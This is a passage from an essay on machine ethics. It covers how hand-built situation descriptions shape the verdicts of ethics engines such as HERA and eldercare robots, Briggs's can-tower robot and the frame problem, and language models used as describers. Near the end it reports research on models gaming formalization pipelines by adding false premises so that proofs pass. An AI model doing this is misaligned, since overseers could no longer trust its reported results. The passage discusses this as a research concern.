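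Scoring an outcome by where a person ends up also ignores why they went there. A plumber who climbs into a hole to mend a pipe ends up in the same place as someone who falls in. If being in the hole scores 10, the robot will keep driving in front of the plumber while he tries to do his job. The team could mark this hole as harmless, but then the robot would not protect the next person who walks towards it looking at a phone.

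### HERA and the robot that lies

The causal models in HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents) include purposes as well as physical events. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) argued that a robot should know several ethical theories instead of one. More people are likely to accept an action that the theories agree on, and the robot can hesitate and ask a person when the theories disagree. The team also built IMMANUEL, a robot that uses the HERA library and explains its decisions.

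All the theories use the same model of the situation, which consists of possible actions, their consequences, equations for what causes what, the intentions behind each action, and a whole number for the value of each action and consequence. Everything except the values is either true or false, so the model cannot represent a consequence as 70 per cent likely.

One of their examples is about a robot that looks after an elderly man, Mr Smith, who will not exercise. The robot tells him that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. This is a lie, but it works. The model looks like this:

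| Part of the model | Content |
|---|---|
| Actions | Lie, or refrain from lying |
| Causes | The lie produces a false belief, which motivates him; motivation leads to exercise, and exercise to health |
| Intentions when lying | To tell the lie, and to make Mr Smith healthy |
| Values | False belief -1, health +5, ill health -5 |

The utilitarian principle permits the action with the highest total. Lying totals -1 + 5 = 4. Refraining totals -5 if the absence of a false belief counts as 0, so the robot should lie.

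The principle of double effect, which has its roots in Catholic theology, allows harm as a side effect of a good action but not as a means to a good end. In HERA, an action must meet five conditions: the act itself is not bad, the agent intends nothing bad, the agent intends something good, nothing bad is a means to something good, and the consequences are good on balance. The lie meets all of these except the fourth, so the principle forbids it. The false belief is a bad means to a good end, because without it Mr Smith would not exercise or become healthy.

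The Pareto principle rules out an action only if another is better in some respect and worse in none. Lying is better for Mr Smith's health and worse for the truth of his beliefs, so the principle permits both lying and refraining.

The three theories give three different answers, but these answers depend heavily on a single number as well as on the theory. Suppose the person writing the model considers the junkyard story harmless encouragement and gives the false belief a value of 0 instead of -1. The principle of double effect now permits the lie, since nothing bad is a means to anything. The Pareto principle now forbids telling the truth, because lying is better for Mr Smith's health and no longer worse in any respect. The utilitarian verdict stays the same, and would change only if the false belief scored below -10.

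Lindner and colleagues wrote every entry in this model themselves, and they noted that someone who thinks lying is wrong in itself could attach the -1 to the act instead of to the belief. Other entries are also debatable. The model lists Mr Smith's health, but not his false belief, as the robot's aim, although someone who tells a lie normally intends the listener to believe it. It assumes that the belief will motivate him, but he might instead become upset at the thought of losing the robot. It also leaves out other ways to get him to exercise, such as offering to go for a walk with him.

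The causal equations can matter as much as the values. In the trolley dilemma, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people to a track with one. In another dilemma, a boat will sink and drown everyone on board unless the crew throws the heaviest passenger into the sea. Both involve sacrificing one person to save several, but the heaviest passenger dies whatever the crew does, and Lindner and colleagues pointed out that a model with separate victims for each action would misrepresent the case. With the correct equations, the Pareto principle permits both actions in the trolley dilemma but forbids the crew to do nothing. The person writing those equations has to notice that the passenger would drown anyway.

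### More theories, more entries

The 2020 survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* praised HERA's flexibility but objected that a person has to build the causal models beforehand. The robot cannot change them when it receives new information or enters a new environment.

Adding an ethical theory can increase how much of a situation must be described. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) extended HERA to cover Kant's rule against treating a person merely as a means. The extended model also needs a list of everyone whose interests count and a record of which actions and consequences help or harm each of them. "Treated as a means" can have more than one meaning. On one reading, the man on the side track is not a means, since the five would survive whether or not the trolley killed him. On a stricter reading, he is, because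 diverting the trolley directly affects him, and the rule then forbids diverting it. Lindner and Bentzen left the choice of reading to the person who writes the model.

A small modelling error can have absurd results. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a smart home that runs on Juno, a re-implementation of HERA, and uses the principle of double effect. The house is on fire, it is dark outside, and the system controls the lights. One version of the model assigns -1 to having the lights on, -1 to people leaving the house and +10 to people being safe. Turning on the lights lets people see, which lets them leave, which makes them safe. The principle forbids the house to turn on the lights because two slightly bad things would be the means to a very good one.

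A priest or philosopher applying the doctrine by hand would never have listed leaving a burning house as an evil. People make such corrections without noticing, but the program used the values it had. One could also blame the rule for treating a wasted minute of electricity like a serious wrong.

### Outside the bathroom door

In more recent work on eldercare robots, some of the description is computed during the simulation. *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (2023), a preprint, describes a robot that follows an elderly resident around the home to record daily activities. The resident goes into the bathroom, tells the robot not to follow, and does not come out. The robot can wait outside, go in, or leave to charge its battery.

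The home is a 13-by-13 grid, and the robot can see objects up to three steps away but not through walls. It has three fixed rules, one of which forbids it from entering a room after the resident has told it to stay out. At every step, it also scores each possible action for the resident's autonomy and wellbeing, and for the robot's own availability. The wellbeing score depends on how long the resident has been out of sight, how long visits to the resident's current room usually last, the resident's health and the number of past emergencies.

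"Pro-social rule bending" means deliberately breaking a rule for somebody's benefit. The robot may do this if similar cases in its knowledge base support it and it fits the robot's "character", a set of priorities from 1 to 10. In the experiment, wellbeing had a priority of 9, and autonomy and availability each had a priority of 3.

In these simulations, visits to the bathroom lasted ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of five. The researchers compared the rule-bending robot with one that always obeyed the rules and one that added up the scores like a utilitarian. When the resident never came out, the rule-bending robot went in after about 15 minutes, the utilitarian one went in only after a long time, and the obedient one stayed outside. In another run, the resident was just slow and came out after 20 minutes. The rule-bending robot had already gone in, violating the resident's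 autonomy unnecessarily.

Until the twentieth minute, the robot had the same information in both runs. It could not distinguish an unconscious resident from one who was washing their hair, so no rule could have made it enter in the first run and wait in the second. A human carer would knock and listen for an answer, but the robot's three actions did not include knocking.

The designers' formula lowers the wellbeing score to zero at 15 minutes, which is the average length of a bathroom visit plus one standard deviation. If visit lengths follow a bell curve, about one ordinary visit in six lasts longer than that, so a healthy resident who uses the bathroom six times a day could expect the robot to come in about once a day. Whether finding an injured person sooner justifies that intrusion is a moral question, which the designers already answered in choosing the formula.

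Practice has changed somewhat since HERA's first examples. The scores now respond to what happens, and an experienced eldercare practitioner checked the knowledge base. But the designers still chose the features and wrote the formulas. They said they had created the formulas for the simulator and would need to make them more accurate for real use. The simulator also supplied everything the robot saw.

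Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) used the same architecture for a robot that reminds a resident to take a medicine, in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*. The resident acknowledges the reminder but does not take the medicine, and the robot can report this to a care worker, record it or remind the resident again. The description of the situation includes the medicine's importance, on a scale from 1 to 3, which the value-driven robot's ten perceptions had left out. A practitioner with more than ten years' experience gave opinions on the stored cases, and ethicists assessed the robot's behaviour. Ramanayake and Nallur assumed that the robot can detect fairly accurately whether the resident has taken the medicine, and that a resident who misses a dose means to miss it. Merely recording a missed dose therefore counts as respecting the resident's autonomy, even if the resident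 forgot to take it.

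## A robot with one rule: how the frame and grounding problems enter

When an ethics engine gives a bad verdict, it is often hard to tell whether the rule or the description of the situation was at fault. In 2012 Gordon Briggs, then at Tufts University, tried to remove this doubt with a thought experiment about a robot with a single ethical rule, so simple that a program could apply it perfectly. Anything the robot does wrong must then come from the information it applies the rule to.

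The robot is in a room with several towers of soda cans in different colours. It has a list of who owns the cans of each colour, and it takes orders in English from an operator. Its rule is that it is unethical to knock down a tower that does not belong to the operator. The red tower belongs to someone who is not in the room, and the operator owns all the others.

Briggs considered a rule against harming people, but he chose one about cans because it requires less perception and reasoning from the robot. He also remarked that realistic data on how people and robots interact is a bit tricky to get when the subject is lethal force.

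### Effects that nobody coded

Briggs called his first robot M1. When the operator orders it to knock down the red tower, it looks up the tower's owner and refuses. But M1 also obeys commands to go straight, turn left, turn right and go backwards. The operator steers it to face the red tower, then tells it to go straight, and M1 drives through the cans.

M1 went wrong because nothing in its program connected "go straight" with "knock down", not because it misapplied its rule about knocking down towers. Dennett's first robot made the same kind of mistake with the wagon and the bomb.

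A programmer can add the missing inference that going straight destroys a tower directly in front of the robot. The operator then sends the robot into a green tower with the red one hidden behind it, or has it knock over a green tower that will topple into the red one. Each trick requires another inference rule, and the hidden tower also requires better perception. If the robot can also move towers, throw things and repaint cans, the programmer has many more effects to code. Briggs imagined an evil mastermind looking for gaps between what the robot can physically cause and what it can infer.

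Since logicians have solved the narrow frame problem, it may seem odd that M1 still has this trouble. The basic idea of the solutions, which Raymond Reiter and Murray Shanahan, among others, worked out, is that things stay as they are unless something changes them. In Reiter's version, the programmer writes one statement for each changeable property. For the towers, it could be:

A tower is standing after an action if and only if the action sets it up, or it was already standing and the action does not knock it over.

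A similar statement covers ownership, which changes when someone sells a tower, as in Lormand's example of selling a lamp. With twenty actions and fifty properties, the programmer writes fifty such statements instead of up to a thousand separate ones.

This saves a lot of work, but each statement is correct only if its list of actions is complete. If "go straight" is missing from the list of actions that can knock a tower over, the robot deduces that the red tower will still be standing after the collision, which is worse than making no prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the frame problem adds that a full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, uncertain effects, continuous change and indirect effects. One tower toppling into another is an indirect effect. Logicians can represent it, but the program still needs to know which towers are close enough to hit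 each other.

### Too many inferences

If a programmer did code every effect, the robot might end up like Dennett's second one, which was still working out the implications of its actions when the bomb went off. With four movement commands, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences of ten commands. With three more actions, for moving towers, throwing objects and repainting cans, there are about 282 million. Briggs worried that a robotic weapon might be computing the millions of ways its operators could be misusing it when it should be defending them against an attack. He thought the prospect of such paralysis might persuade decision-makers to leave out ethical controls altogether.

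These figures overstate the difficulty. A robot that checks each command just before carrying it out only needs to predict the next few seconds, which is enough to stop the operator from steering it into the red tower. But a series of commands can break the rule even if each one passes the check. The operator could order the robot to paint the red tower green, which knocks nothing down, and the next day order it to knock down the green tower. If the robot identifies a tower's owner by its colour, it will obey both orders. To detect the plan on the first day, it would have to consider why someone would want the tower repainted.

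It is unclear how fast the work grows in realistic cases. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) described the subject as largely unexplored and analyses of ethical actions and plans as still at an early stage.

One remedy is to restrict the domain. In a room with nothing but cans, a programmer could probably list every effect that matters, or put a fence around the red tower. EthEl, the Andersons' medication reminder, needed to consider only a patient, a medicine and a clock. This is sound engineering, but somebody must decide beforehand what will matter, and the room must stay roughly as the designers expected. If a visitor leaves her laptop behind a green tower, a robot whose vocabulary covers only towers, colours and owners may knock the cans onto it.

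Briggs also discussed two features of Arkin's design for the ethical governor that might help a robot that cannot check everything. One is a "responsibility adviser", which lets a human override the governor after entering credentials, so there is a record of who did it. This would end the paralysis. In the can room, however, it would give the decision to the person who wants the red tower knocked down, although the record might deter him.

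The other feature is a counter for simulated guilt. It goes up when the robot learns or deduces that it has acted unethically, and the robot then behaves more cautiously. This requires the robot to find out that something went wrong, though not which inference was missing. If M1 never registers that the fallen cans belonged to someone else, its counter stays at zero. Briggs suggested treating the counter as a measure of the robot's trust in its own ethical competence. A similar measure of trust in the operator could help the robot decide how much computation to spend checking for manipulation.

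### An operator who lies

The robot also learns about the room from what people tell it, and Briggs considered three designs for dealing with an operator who lies. He named them GI-1, GI-2 and GI/PS-1, where GI stands for "gullible idiot" and PS for "paranoid skeptic".

| Robot | How it treats the operator's statements | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| GI-1 | Accepts all of them | The operator says that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green, so it knocks the tower down |
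| GI-2 | Tests its sensors and trusts them over the operator | The operator says that the former owner let him have the red tower, so it knocks the tower down |
| GI/PS-1 | Accepts them until it detects an unethical order, then accepts none | A user who forgot which tower was which cannot explain the mistake, because the robot has stopped listening |

GI-1 could have checked the operator's lie with its camera, but GI-2 could not, because no camera can detect that a tower has changed owners. The operator's claim might also have been true. People often give away their belongings in conversation, and a robot that rejected every such claim would refuse orders from a tower's rightful new owner. The rule allows the operator to have his own tower destroyed, so the right action depends on a conversation the robot did not hear.

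Briggs suggested that the robot should ask questions. To tell a malicious order from a mistaken one, it has to establish that the operator knows the rule, realises that the order will destroy the tower, and still wants it carried out. When the operator says to go straight, the robot can point out that this will knock down the red tower. An honest operator will apologise, but a dishonest one can lie again. Briggs admitted that it would not be easy to judge people's honesty from more of their own statements, and he did not claim to have a complete solution. He thought one promising approach came from research by Will Bridewell and Alistair Isaac on doctors whose patients may be addicts seeking painkillers. The doctor considers several hypotheses about the patient's state of mind, such as ill intent or ignorance, and tests them as the conversation goes on.

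GI-2's mistake also casts some doubt on the separation between perfect ethics and faulty input. The robot has to decide how much evidence of ownership is enough. A shop assistant might take a customer's word about a forgotten umbrella but ask for papers before handing over a car, because a false claim to the car would do more damage. Deciding what to accept as a fact therefore also takes moral judgement, which the robot's one rule does not provide.

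### An argument without a robot

Briggs concluded that even a perfect ethical reasoner would not be enough to make a robot behave ethically. The robot would still have to turn its perceptions and knowledge of the world into the morally relevant details that the reasoner takes as input. To do that, it would need to solve the frame problem in moral domains and work out what people believe and intend. He called these difficulties "nothing short of the general longstanding problems of AI", but saw nothing that made them unsolvable in principle.

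Briggs's argument rests on failures he devised to illustrate particular gaps, and he reported no trials. One convincing counterexample is enough to show that good rules are not sufficient, and M1 is convincing. But the argument cannot show how often descriptions fail in practice, or whether description was what held back the actual ethics engines. Because Briggs stipulated that the robot's rule was perfect, bad rules could not have caused its failures. His operator is also unusually determined and malicious, whereas a robot in a care home would probably be misled more often by people who had forgotten which object was which.

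### Owned, harmed, surrendering

In discussing the frame problem, Briggs listed repainting among the actions that would make the programmer's task a nightmare. The repainted tower also raises the symbol-grounding problem. The frame problem concerns which facts and consequences a robot should consider, while the grounding problem concerns whether a symbol such as "owned" corresponds to anything in the world. A robot could have either problem without the other.

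Even if the can-tower robot had a perfect solution to the frame problem, and could immediately find every consequence that matters for any description and order, it could still be wrong about who owns a tower. If the operator painted the red tower green overnight, the camera would register green in the morning. The robot's list gives the operator as the owner of green cans, so the robot would validly deduce that knocking down the tower would break no rule. The mistake arises because its designers connected the symbol "belongs to the operator" only to colours, which no longer indicate ownership once the cans are repainted.

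Now imagine instead that the robot has perfect grounding. Its symbols always represent the towers and their owners accurately, even after a tower is repainted or sold. Facing the red tower, it correctly registers that the tower is standing and belongs to somebody else. But it has no inference that links driving forward with falling cans, so when the operator tells it to go straight, it drives into the tower and knocks it over. It then correctly registers that the tower has fallen.

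Some terms are much harder to ground than others. Harnad's learned feature detectors would suit "red" and "tower", because red things and towers look a certain way. "Surrendering" has conventional signs, such as raised hands or a white flag, but a man might also raise his hands to stretch or to lure soldiers closer. "Harmed" applies to a cut hand but also to a ruined reputation, which leaves no visible mark. Owned things have no particular look. A programmer could try to build "owned" from simpler symbols, perhaps by having the robot record who hands what to whom, but handing over a gift looks just like handing over a loan.

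People can make ownership easier for machines to detect. Library barcodes link each book to a register that staff keep up to date, and a barcode on each tower would defeat the paint trick. The robot's symbol would be accurate as long as the register was correct and nobody swapped the labels. A register for harm or surrender is harder to imagine.

Dennett explained why theorists easily overlook such difficulties. His example is a child who stops taking cookies from the jar because she is spanked each time she tries. The traditional explanation is that she has come to connect reaching for a cookie with pain. This leaves out how the idea of pain makes her hold back, when it might have made her pirouette or recite poetry. The explanation sounds complete because we know what pain means and how people react to it. Anyone building such a child would have to design the idea to have the right effect.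 The word "harm" in an ethics engine's rule can mislead us in the same way. We know which events it should apply to, but the program has only the connections its designers gave it.

### Moral relevance

In Dennett's story about the bomb, the robot's only task is to look after itself, so only facts that affect its survival matter to it. A robot that must also act ethically has much more to consider, such as whether the wagon belongs to someone or whether a cleaner is standing in the corridor where it leaves the bomb.

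*Moral machines and the threat of ethical nihilism* (Beavers, 2011) uses the term "moral frame problem" for a difficulty that affects both Kantian and utilitarian designs. Both could face it in the can room. A utilitarian robot has to decide how far to trace the effects of knocking down the tower. The owner will be disappointed, and so may the friend who spent an afternoon helping to build it. A Kantian robot has to ask whether everyone could act on its maxim, the principle behind its action, so it must first state the maxim. "Knock down towers when told to" and "destroy other people's property when told to" both fit the order, but the second is much harder to defend as a rule for everyone. The robot has to decide which facts belong in the maxim before Kant's test can help.

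However, much of the knowledge a robot needs for this is not especially moral. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) gives the example of a choice between cake and death, which it calls trivial for moral philosophy, but a machine without the relevant background knowledge could find it hard. A machine would also need some of that knowledge, such as what death does to people, for ordinary tasks like planning a birthday party. Ethics seems to make the frame problem worse mainly by increasing the number of people whose interests count, and so the number of facts that might matter.

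### Reasons that change sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends holism about reasons, the view that the same feature can count for an action in one case, against it in another, and not at all in a third. His view would make selecting the relevant facts harder still. Dancy rejects atomism, the idea that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case must do so in every case. He attributes atomism to Ross, whose prima facie duties many ethics engines use. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it at dinner but a reason to keep quiet at a funeral. Holism requires only that every reason could count differently in some possible case, so a few reasons might in fact always count the same way.

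Someone else's ownership of a tower is normally a reason to leave it alone, but it can also be the reason to aim at it, as when two children each build a tower of cans and try to knock down the other's with a ball. If one of them were the robot's operator and asked it to join in, Briggs's rule would make it refuse. A programmer could add an exception for games. But if the other child has gone in for dinner, the game is over and her tower is off limits again, unless she called back that her friend could have one last throw. Particularists, who deny that morality depends on general principles, think that exceptions are common and that exceptions to exceptions are not unusual, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*.

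This affects the format of a description as well as the rule. A duty in GenEth always maximises or always minimises its feature, so the feature cannot count for an action in one case and against it in another. If Dancy is right, a person cannot tell whether a feature counts for or against an action without looking at the rest of the situation, and it may be impossible to list in advance what to look for.

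GenEth's user could respond by choosing a different feature. "Destroys someone else's property" counts in favour of an action when the children play, but "destroys someone's property against their will" seems always to count against an action. Philosophers sympathetic to particularism disagree about whether any feature always counts the same way. Some accept that the justice of an action is always a reason in its favour, but Dancy's more radical view rejects even principles of this kind.

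Even if the new feature is reliable, it is harder to detect. A robot can use a camera and a list of owners to establish that a tower belongs to someone else, but it has to understand the game and what the children agreed to establish that the owner would object. Rules based on easily detected features tend to have many exceptions, and the features that would avoid those exceptions often require moral judgement to apply. The Andersons' early programs used features that require such judgement, such as harm and respect for autonomy. Their rules could be short partly because the people who supplied the duty levels had already dealt with many of the exceptions.

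A designer can move a difficulty between the rules and the descriptions by choosing different features, which makes it harder to say which of the two kept the engines from being used outside the laboratory. A rule against destroying other people's property looks bad if it fails during a game. If the designer narrows it to destruction against the owner's will, the rule looks fine, but the robot now has to find out what the owner wants.

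### From the frame problem to moral principles

Philosophers have also used the frame problem as evidence about morality itself. Horgan and Timmons (2009), in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, started from the common view in cognitive science that thinking consists of manipulating mental representations by rules that one could write as a computer program. This view has had persistent trouble explaining how people find what is relevant. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

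1. People are good at recognising what is relevant, and this ability probably does not consist of following such rules.
2. Moral judgement depends on the same ability.
3. People can therefore master morality even if no set of exceptionless general principles fully captures it.
4. This removes one reason for thinking that such a set must exist.

Horgan and Timmons claimed only that the lessons of the frame problem "bode well" for this view of morality. If they are right, it may be impossible to write a complete set of exceptionless principles, however well a team describes situations.

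One objection is that how people reach moral judgements may reveal little about what makes those judgements correct. Strong chess players often find a good move by feel, although the rules of chess are exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between standards, which explain why actions are right or wrong, and guides, which help people decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success on the stock market is, but it helps little in choosing shares. Similarly, some version of utilitarianism could be the correct standard without exception, even if people could not use it to make everyday decisions.

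That reply may save exceptionless principles, but it does not help someone building an ethics engine, who needs principles that can guide action. A robot programmed to maximise happiness has the same problem as an investor who knows only to buy low and sell high. It must find out what will make people happy before it can choose an action.

### People miss things too

It would be unfair to expect a robot to notice every relevant fact, because people don't. Dennett called the broad frame problem "everyone's problem" and illustrated it with a midnight snack. To make a sandwich and pour a beer, he had to know that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, and he would have changed his plan if he had heard that the turkey was poisoned. People use such knowledge constantly without being able to explain how, but they sometimes fail to use it. A visitor to the can room might know that her rucksack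 sticks out behind her and still back into the red tower.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the frame problem to argue that computational models cannot capture the interesting activities of the mind. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* replies that his argument rests on a standard of rationality that is impossible to meet. That standard would be just as unreasonable for robots, so it makes more sense to compare them with a reasonably careful person.

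M1 fails even this easier test, because a careful person who had just refused to knock down the red tower would not then walk straight through it. The visitor's mistake is also harder to exploit than M1's. She will probably take off her rucksack next time, but M1 will drive into the tower whenever someone gives it the same commands, and so will every other robot running the same program. An operator who discovers the gap can use it on all of them, though a programmer who hears about the broken tower can also correct them all with one update.

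## Language and vision models as describers

Briggs's robot drove through the red tower because no programmer had encoded the fact that driving forward can knock things over. A large language model would probably not need this fact encoded by hand, because it is trained on vast amounts of text, and people have written a good deal about what happens when something heavy hits a stack of cans. In the 2020s, researchers have therefore tried using a trained model to describe the situation and explicit rules or equations to judge it. A model used this way is a learned describer, and it takes over work that physicians, ethicists and transcribers did for the older engines.

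### Test propositions

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) proposed a strict version of this division, in which the principles come from moral philosophy and machine learning establishes only the facts. They objected to machines that learn ethics from people's behaviour, because people often behave badly. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned to converse from Twitter users and was soon repeating racist and misogynistic remarks. Kim and colleagues argued that even good behaviour would not solve the problem, because facts about what people do cannot by themselves imply what anyone ought to do.

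A test proposition connects the two. It is a statement about the world that must be true for an action to be ethical. The system derives it from a principle and an action plan, which consists of an action and the agent's reasons for it. One example of an action plan is for an ambulance to use its siren and lights if they will get it to its destination sooner.

Their generalization principle requires that an agent could rationally believe that everyone with the same reasons might do the same thing, while those reasons still applied. In their notation, an action plan passes if

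◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

C(a) means that the reasons apply to agent a, and A(a) means that a takes the action. The double arrow means that an agent regards the reasons as justifying the action. P means that something is physically possible, and ◇ₐ means that a can rationally believe it. For the ambulance, the test proposition is that siren and lights would still save time if every ambulance used them on every trip, including trips to fetch sandwiches. If evidence shows that most drivers would then ignore sirens, the proposition is false and the plan is unethical.

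Whether drivers would ignore sirens is a factual question, and a trained model might well answer it from surveys or traffic data. But the question depends on how somebody worded the plan. Suppose the designer had written that the ambulance should use its siren if it is carrying a patient in danger and will arrive sooner. If every ambulance followed this plan, sirens would sound only in emergencies, drivers would have reason to keep making way, and the plan would pass. Kim and colleagues require the reasons to be the most general conditions that the agent takes to justify the action, which should stop designers from adding irrelevant details to make a plan pass. Before the trained model has anything to check, somebody still has to recognise that the patient's danger is the reason for using the siren. The system then has to detect that danger.

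Their principle of autonomy avoids most of the grading. It forbids a plan if the agent must believe that the plan is incompatible with someone else's ethical plans. If a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows close behind, the driver can rationally believe that braking will leave the person behind unhurt, even if this is improbable. The driver can't rationally believe that the pedestrian will be unhurt if the car doesn't brake, so the driver should brake. The description only needs to establish whether a harmless outcome is possible. The drawback is that the principle treats a one-in-a-hundred chance of avoiding a crash the same as near certainty.

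The utilitarian principle does need grades, because to decide whether a car may pull out into moving traffic without waiting for a gap, the system has to compare the total utility of pulling out with that of waiting. The comparison depends partly on what local drivers expect, which a survey could establish. Kim and colleagues did not address the engineering or report a working system, so their proposal doesn't show how often a trained model would judge test propositions correctly.

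### Features for a separate judge

Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, built a system in which a language model describes a case and a separate component judges it. They aimed to predict what people would say about the case, not to determine what is right.

The study used 148 short scenarios about breaking a rule. In some, a person skips a queue. In others, a stranger pays a man to damage his neighbour's property. The rest take place at a summer camp that has banned cannonballing into the pool because the splashes would ruin pictures in the nearby art tent. In one, a girl jumps in to escape a bee. Many people had judged each scenario, so the system could try to predict how acceptable people found an action as well as whether they judged it acceptable overall.

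OpenAI's GPT-4 supplied the values of the morally relevant features. In the pool case, it answered questions such as whether the children in the tent would be distracted, on a four-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", which Kwon and colleagues coded as 1 to 4. They varied who chose the features and what turned the values into a judgement.

| Who chose the features | Who supplied the values | What made the judgement | Accuracy | Average error |
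|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Regression | 83.3% | 0.10 |
| Psychologists | GPT-4 | Regression | 84.1% | 0.10 |
| Psychologists | GPT-4 | Psychological models | 84.1% | 0.11 |
| Psychologists | People | Psychological models | 88.1% | 0.08 |
| Nobody | Nobody | GPT-4 alone | 84.3% | 0.29 |

The third and fourth rows come closest to isolating the effect of the description, because only the source of the values changes. The system got 15.9 per cent of the scenarios wrong with GPT-4's values and 11.9 per cent wrong with people's values. About a quarter of the errors disappeared when people described the scenarios. That is only five or six scenarios, and a far smaller loss than Brüninghaus and Ashley found when a program from the 2000s identified the factors in legal cases.

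One of the psychological models shows how a description affects the prediction. For damage to property, the probability that people find Hank's action acceptable is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(-γ(offer - β × cost)))

where the offer is what the stranger pays, the cost is what it would take to undo the damage, β sets how much weight the cost gets, and γ sets how sharply opinion shifts. Suppose β is 2 and the stranger offers $1,000 to have the neighbour's windows broken. The model predicts approval if new windows cost less than $500 and disapproval if they cost more. A describer that estimates $450 and one that estimates $550 lead to opposite predictions.

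GPT-4's estimates of such costs were close to the true figures, while people often guessed too high. Kwon and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might be "too accurate" for its role. People judge Hank by what they imagine the windows cost, so a description with the right price can predict their verdict less well than one with the wrong price. Part of the gap between the third and fourth rows may therefore not be due to bad description. Anyone who wanted the system to judge well rather than match popular opinion would presumably prefer the right price.

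GPT-4 alone was about as accurate as the combined systems, although its average error was much larger. The comparison favours the regression, because Kwon and colleagues had trained it on people's judgements in the same studies. A second experiment gives better evidence for using a separate judge. In it, fishermen can use a powerful new hook that does little harm if one person uses it but wipes out the fish if many do. GPT-4 alone agreed with people's majority view in only half of these cases and took no account of how many fishermen wanted the hook. When GPT-4 only estimated the consequences and a psychological model made the judgement from them, the combination matched the majority view in every case.

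In the first row of the table, GPT-4 chose the features itself, many of them matched the psychologists' list, and the system lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. This suggests progress on selecting features, but GPT-4 had a lot of help, because it received all the scenarios of a study together, with a prompt asking which information mattered across them. The queue scenarios came from *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022), which asked people about line-cutting in a range of situations. Researchers who write such a set vary what they think might matter, so comparing the scenarios reveals many of the relevant features, but a robot that meets one real queue has no variants to compare it with.

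Kwon and colleagues also pointed out that psychologists have no worked-out model for most moral cases. Even if they had a model for every case, it is an open question how a program would pick the right one.

### From prose to proof

Other researchers have used language models to translate prose into formal logic so that a proof program can check the reasoning. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026), each case consists of a premise, a conclusion and an explanation linking the two. GPT-4o or a DeepSeek model translates all three, and the proof program Isabelle/HOL checks whether the conclusion follows. If the proof fails, the language model receives the failed step, rewrites the explanation and tries again, up to three times.

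Of the 103 test cases, 47 involved patterns of reasoning typical of bioethics. GPT-4o did best with KD, a logic of obligation and permission in which whatever is obligatory is also permitted. It reached a valid explanation in 80 cases (77.67 per cent). Ordinary first-order logic led to fewer syntax errors but also fewer valid explanations. Translations into the more elaborate logics of obligation were more often badly formed, especially in bioethics, so a formal language that suits ethics better can be harder for a model to write.

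These failures are errors in the translation or gaps in the explanation. The test could not detect a bad moral principle, because the principles are part of the premise and the proof program only checks what follows from them.

One of the cases resembles MedEthEx's dilemma. A severely confused patient with a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save his life. The premise also includes the principles that one should respect autonomy and that promoting wellbeing is good. According to the explanation, the patient is not mentally competent, so his refusal does not express an autonomous decision and the reason to treat him still holds. The explanation already contains the judgement about autonomy that MedEthEx left to the doctor, so the language model only has to translate it into symbols.

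The repair loop also creates a risk that the model will add false statements. It is useful for a model to add something obvious that an explanation left out. But if the text mentions a mild fever and nothing about confusion, a model could complete the proof by adding that people with fevers cannot make autonomous decisions. Isabelle would accept the proof because the added statement, though false, is not contradictory.

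*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) investigates whether a successful proof rests on a faithful translation, and notes that earlier work on such pipelines concentrated on whether they got the right answer. The usual checks compare a translation with a reference version, but no reference exists when a model invents its own predicates and axioms. *DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over written rules, provides a reference program for each of its cases, but a doctor seeing a new patient would not have such a program.

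In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), the language model also supplies the moral content. Google's Gemma-4 31B reads a passage of text, picks out the ethical dilemmas, and writes each one's facts and two competing duties as constraints for Z3, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together. The prompt includes an instruction to make the duties contradict each other where possible, on the grounds that contradiction makes a situation a genuine dilemma.

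For Victor, the lawyer in the Truth-Teller case, the two duties might become "Victor tells the client" and "Victor does not tell the client". Z3 can confirm that these conflict, but they conflict because the model followed its instructions. The description omits the option of asking an experienced colleague to check the work, just as the human-coded version did. Z3 would not detect the omission, because leaving out an option creates no contradiction.

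### Vignettes as ready-made descriptions

All these systems start from text that a person wrote. A vignette, the short story researchers use to test moral judgement, is already a situation description, though in ordinary prose. A vignette about the woman on the bus would mention the old man's bad leg and the braking, and would almost certainly leave out the car insurance poster.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argued in *Discerning What Matters* that such packaging means "doing much of the work for the model", and they measured how much it helps. In their first experiment, six language models and a group of people without philosophical training responded to 12 published vignettes. They had to identify the morally relevant features, weight them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs. The human answers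 were a fairly strong standard because the researchers kept only the best one for each vignette.

No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, and four models did significantly better at identifying the relevant features. On that task GPT-4o had a modest lead, the largest of any model. The estimate implies that assessors would prefer its answer to the human one about 58 per cent of the time.

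For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. Several of the models now did significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered. The added details may not be the only cause, because the published vignettes may also have been in the models' training data. Either way, high scores on familiar vignettes were weak evidence of how well the models would handle a messier description.

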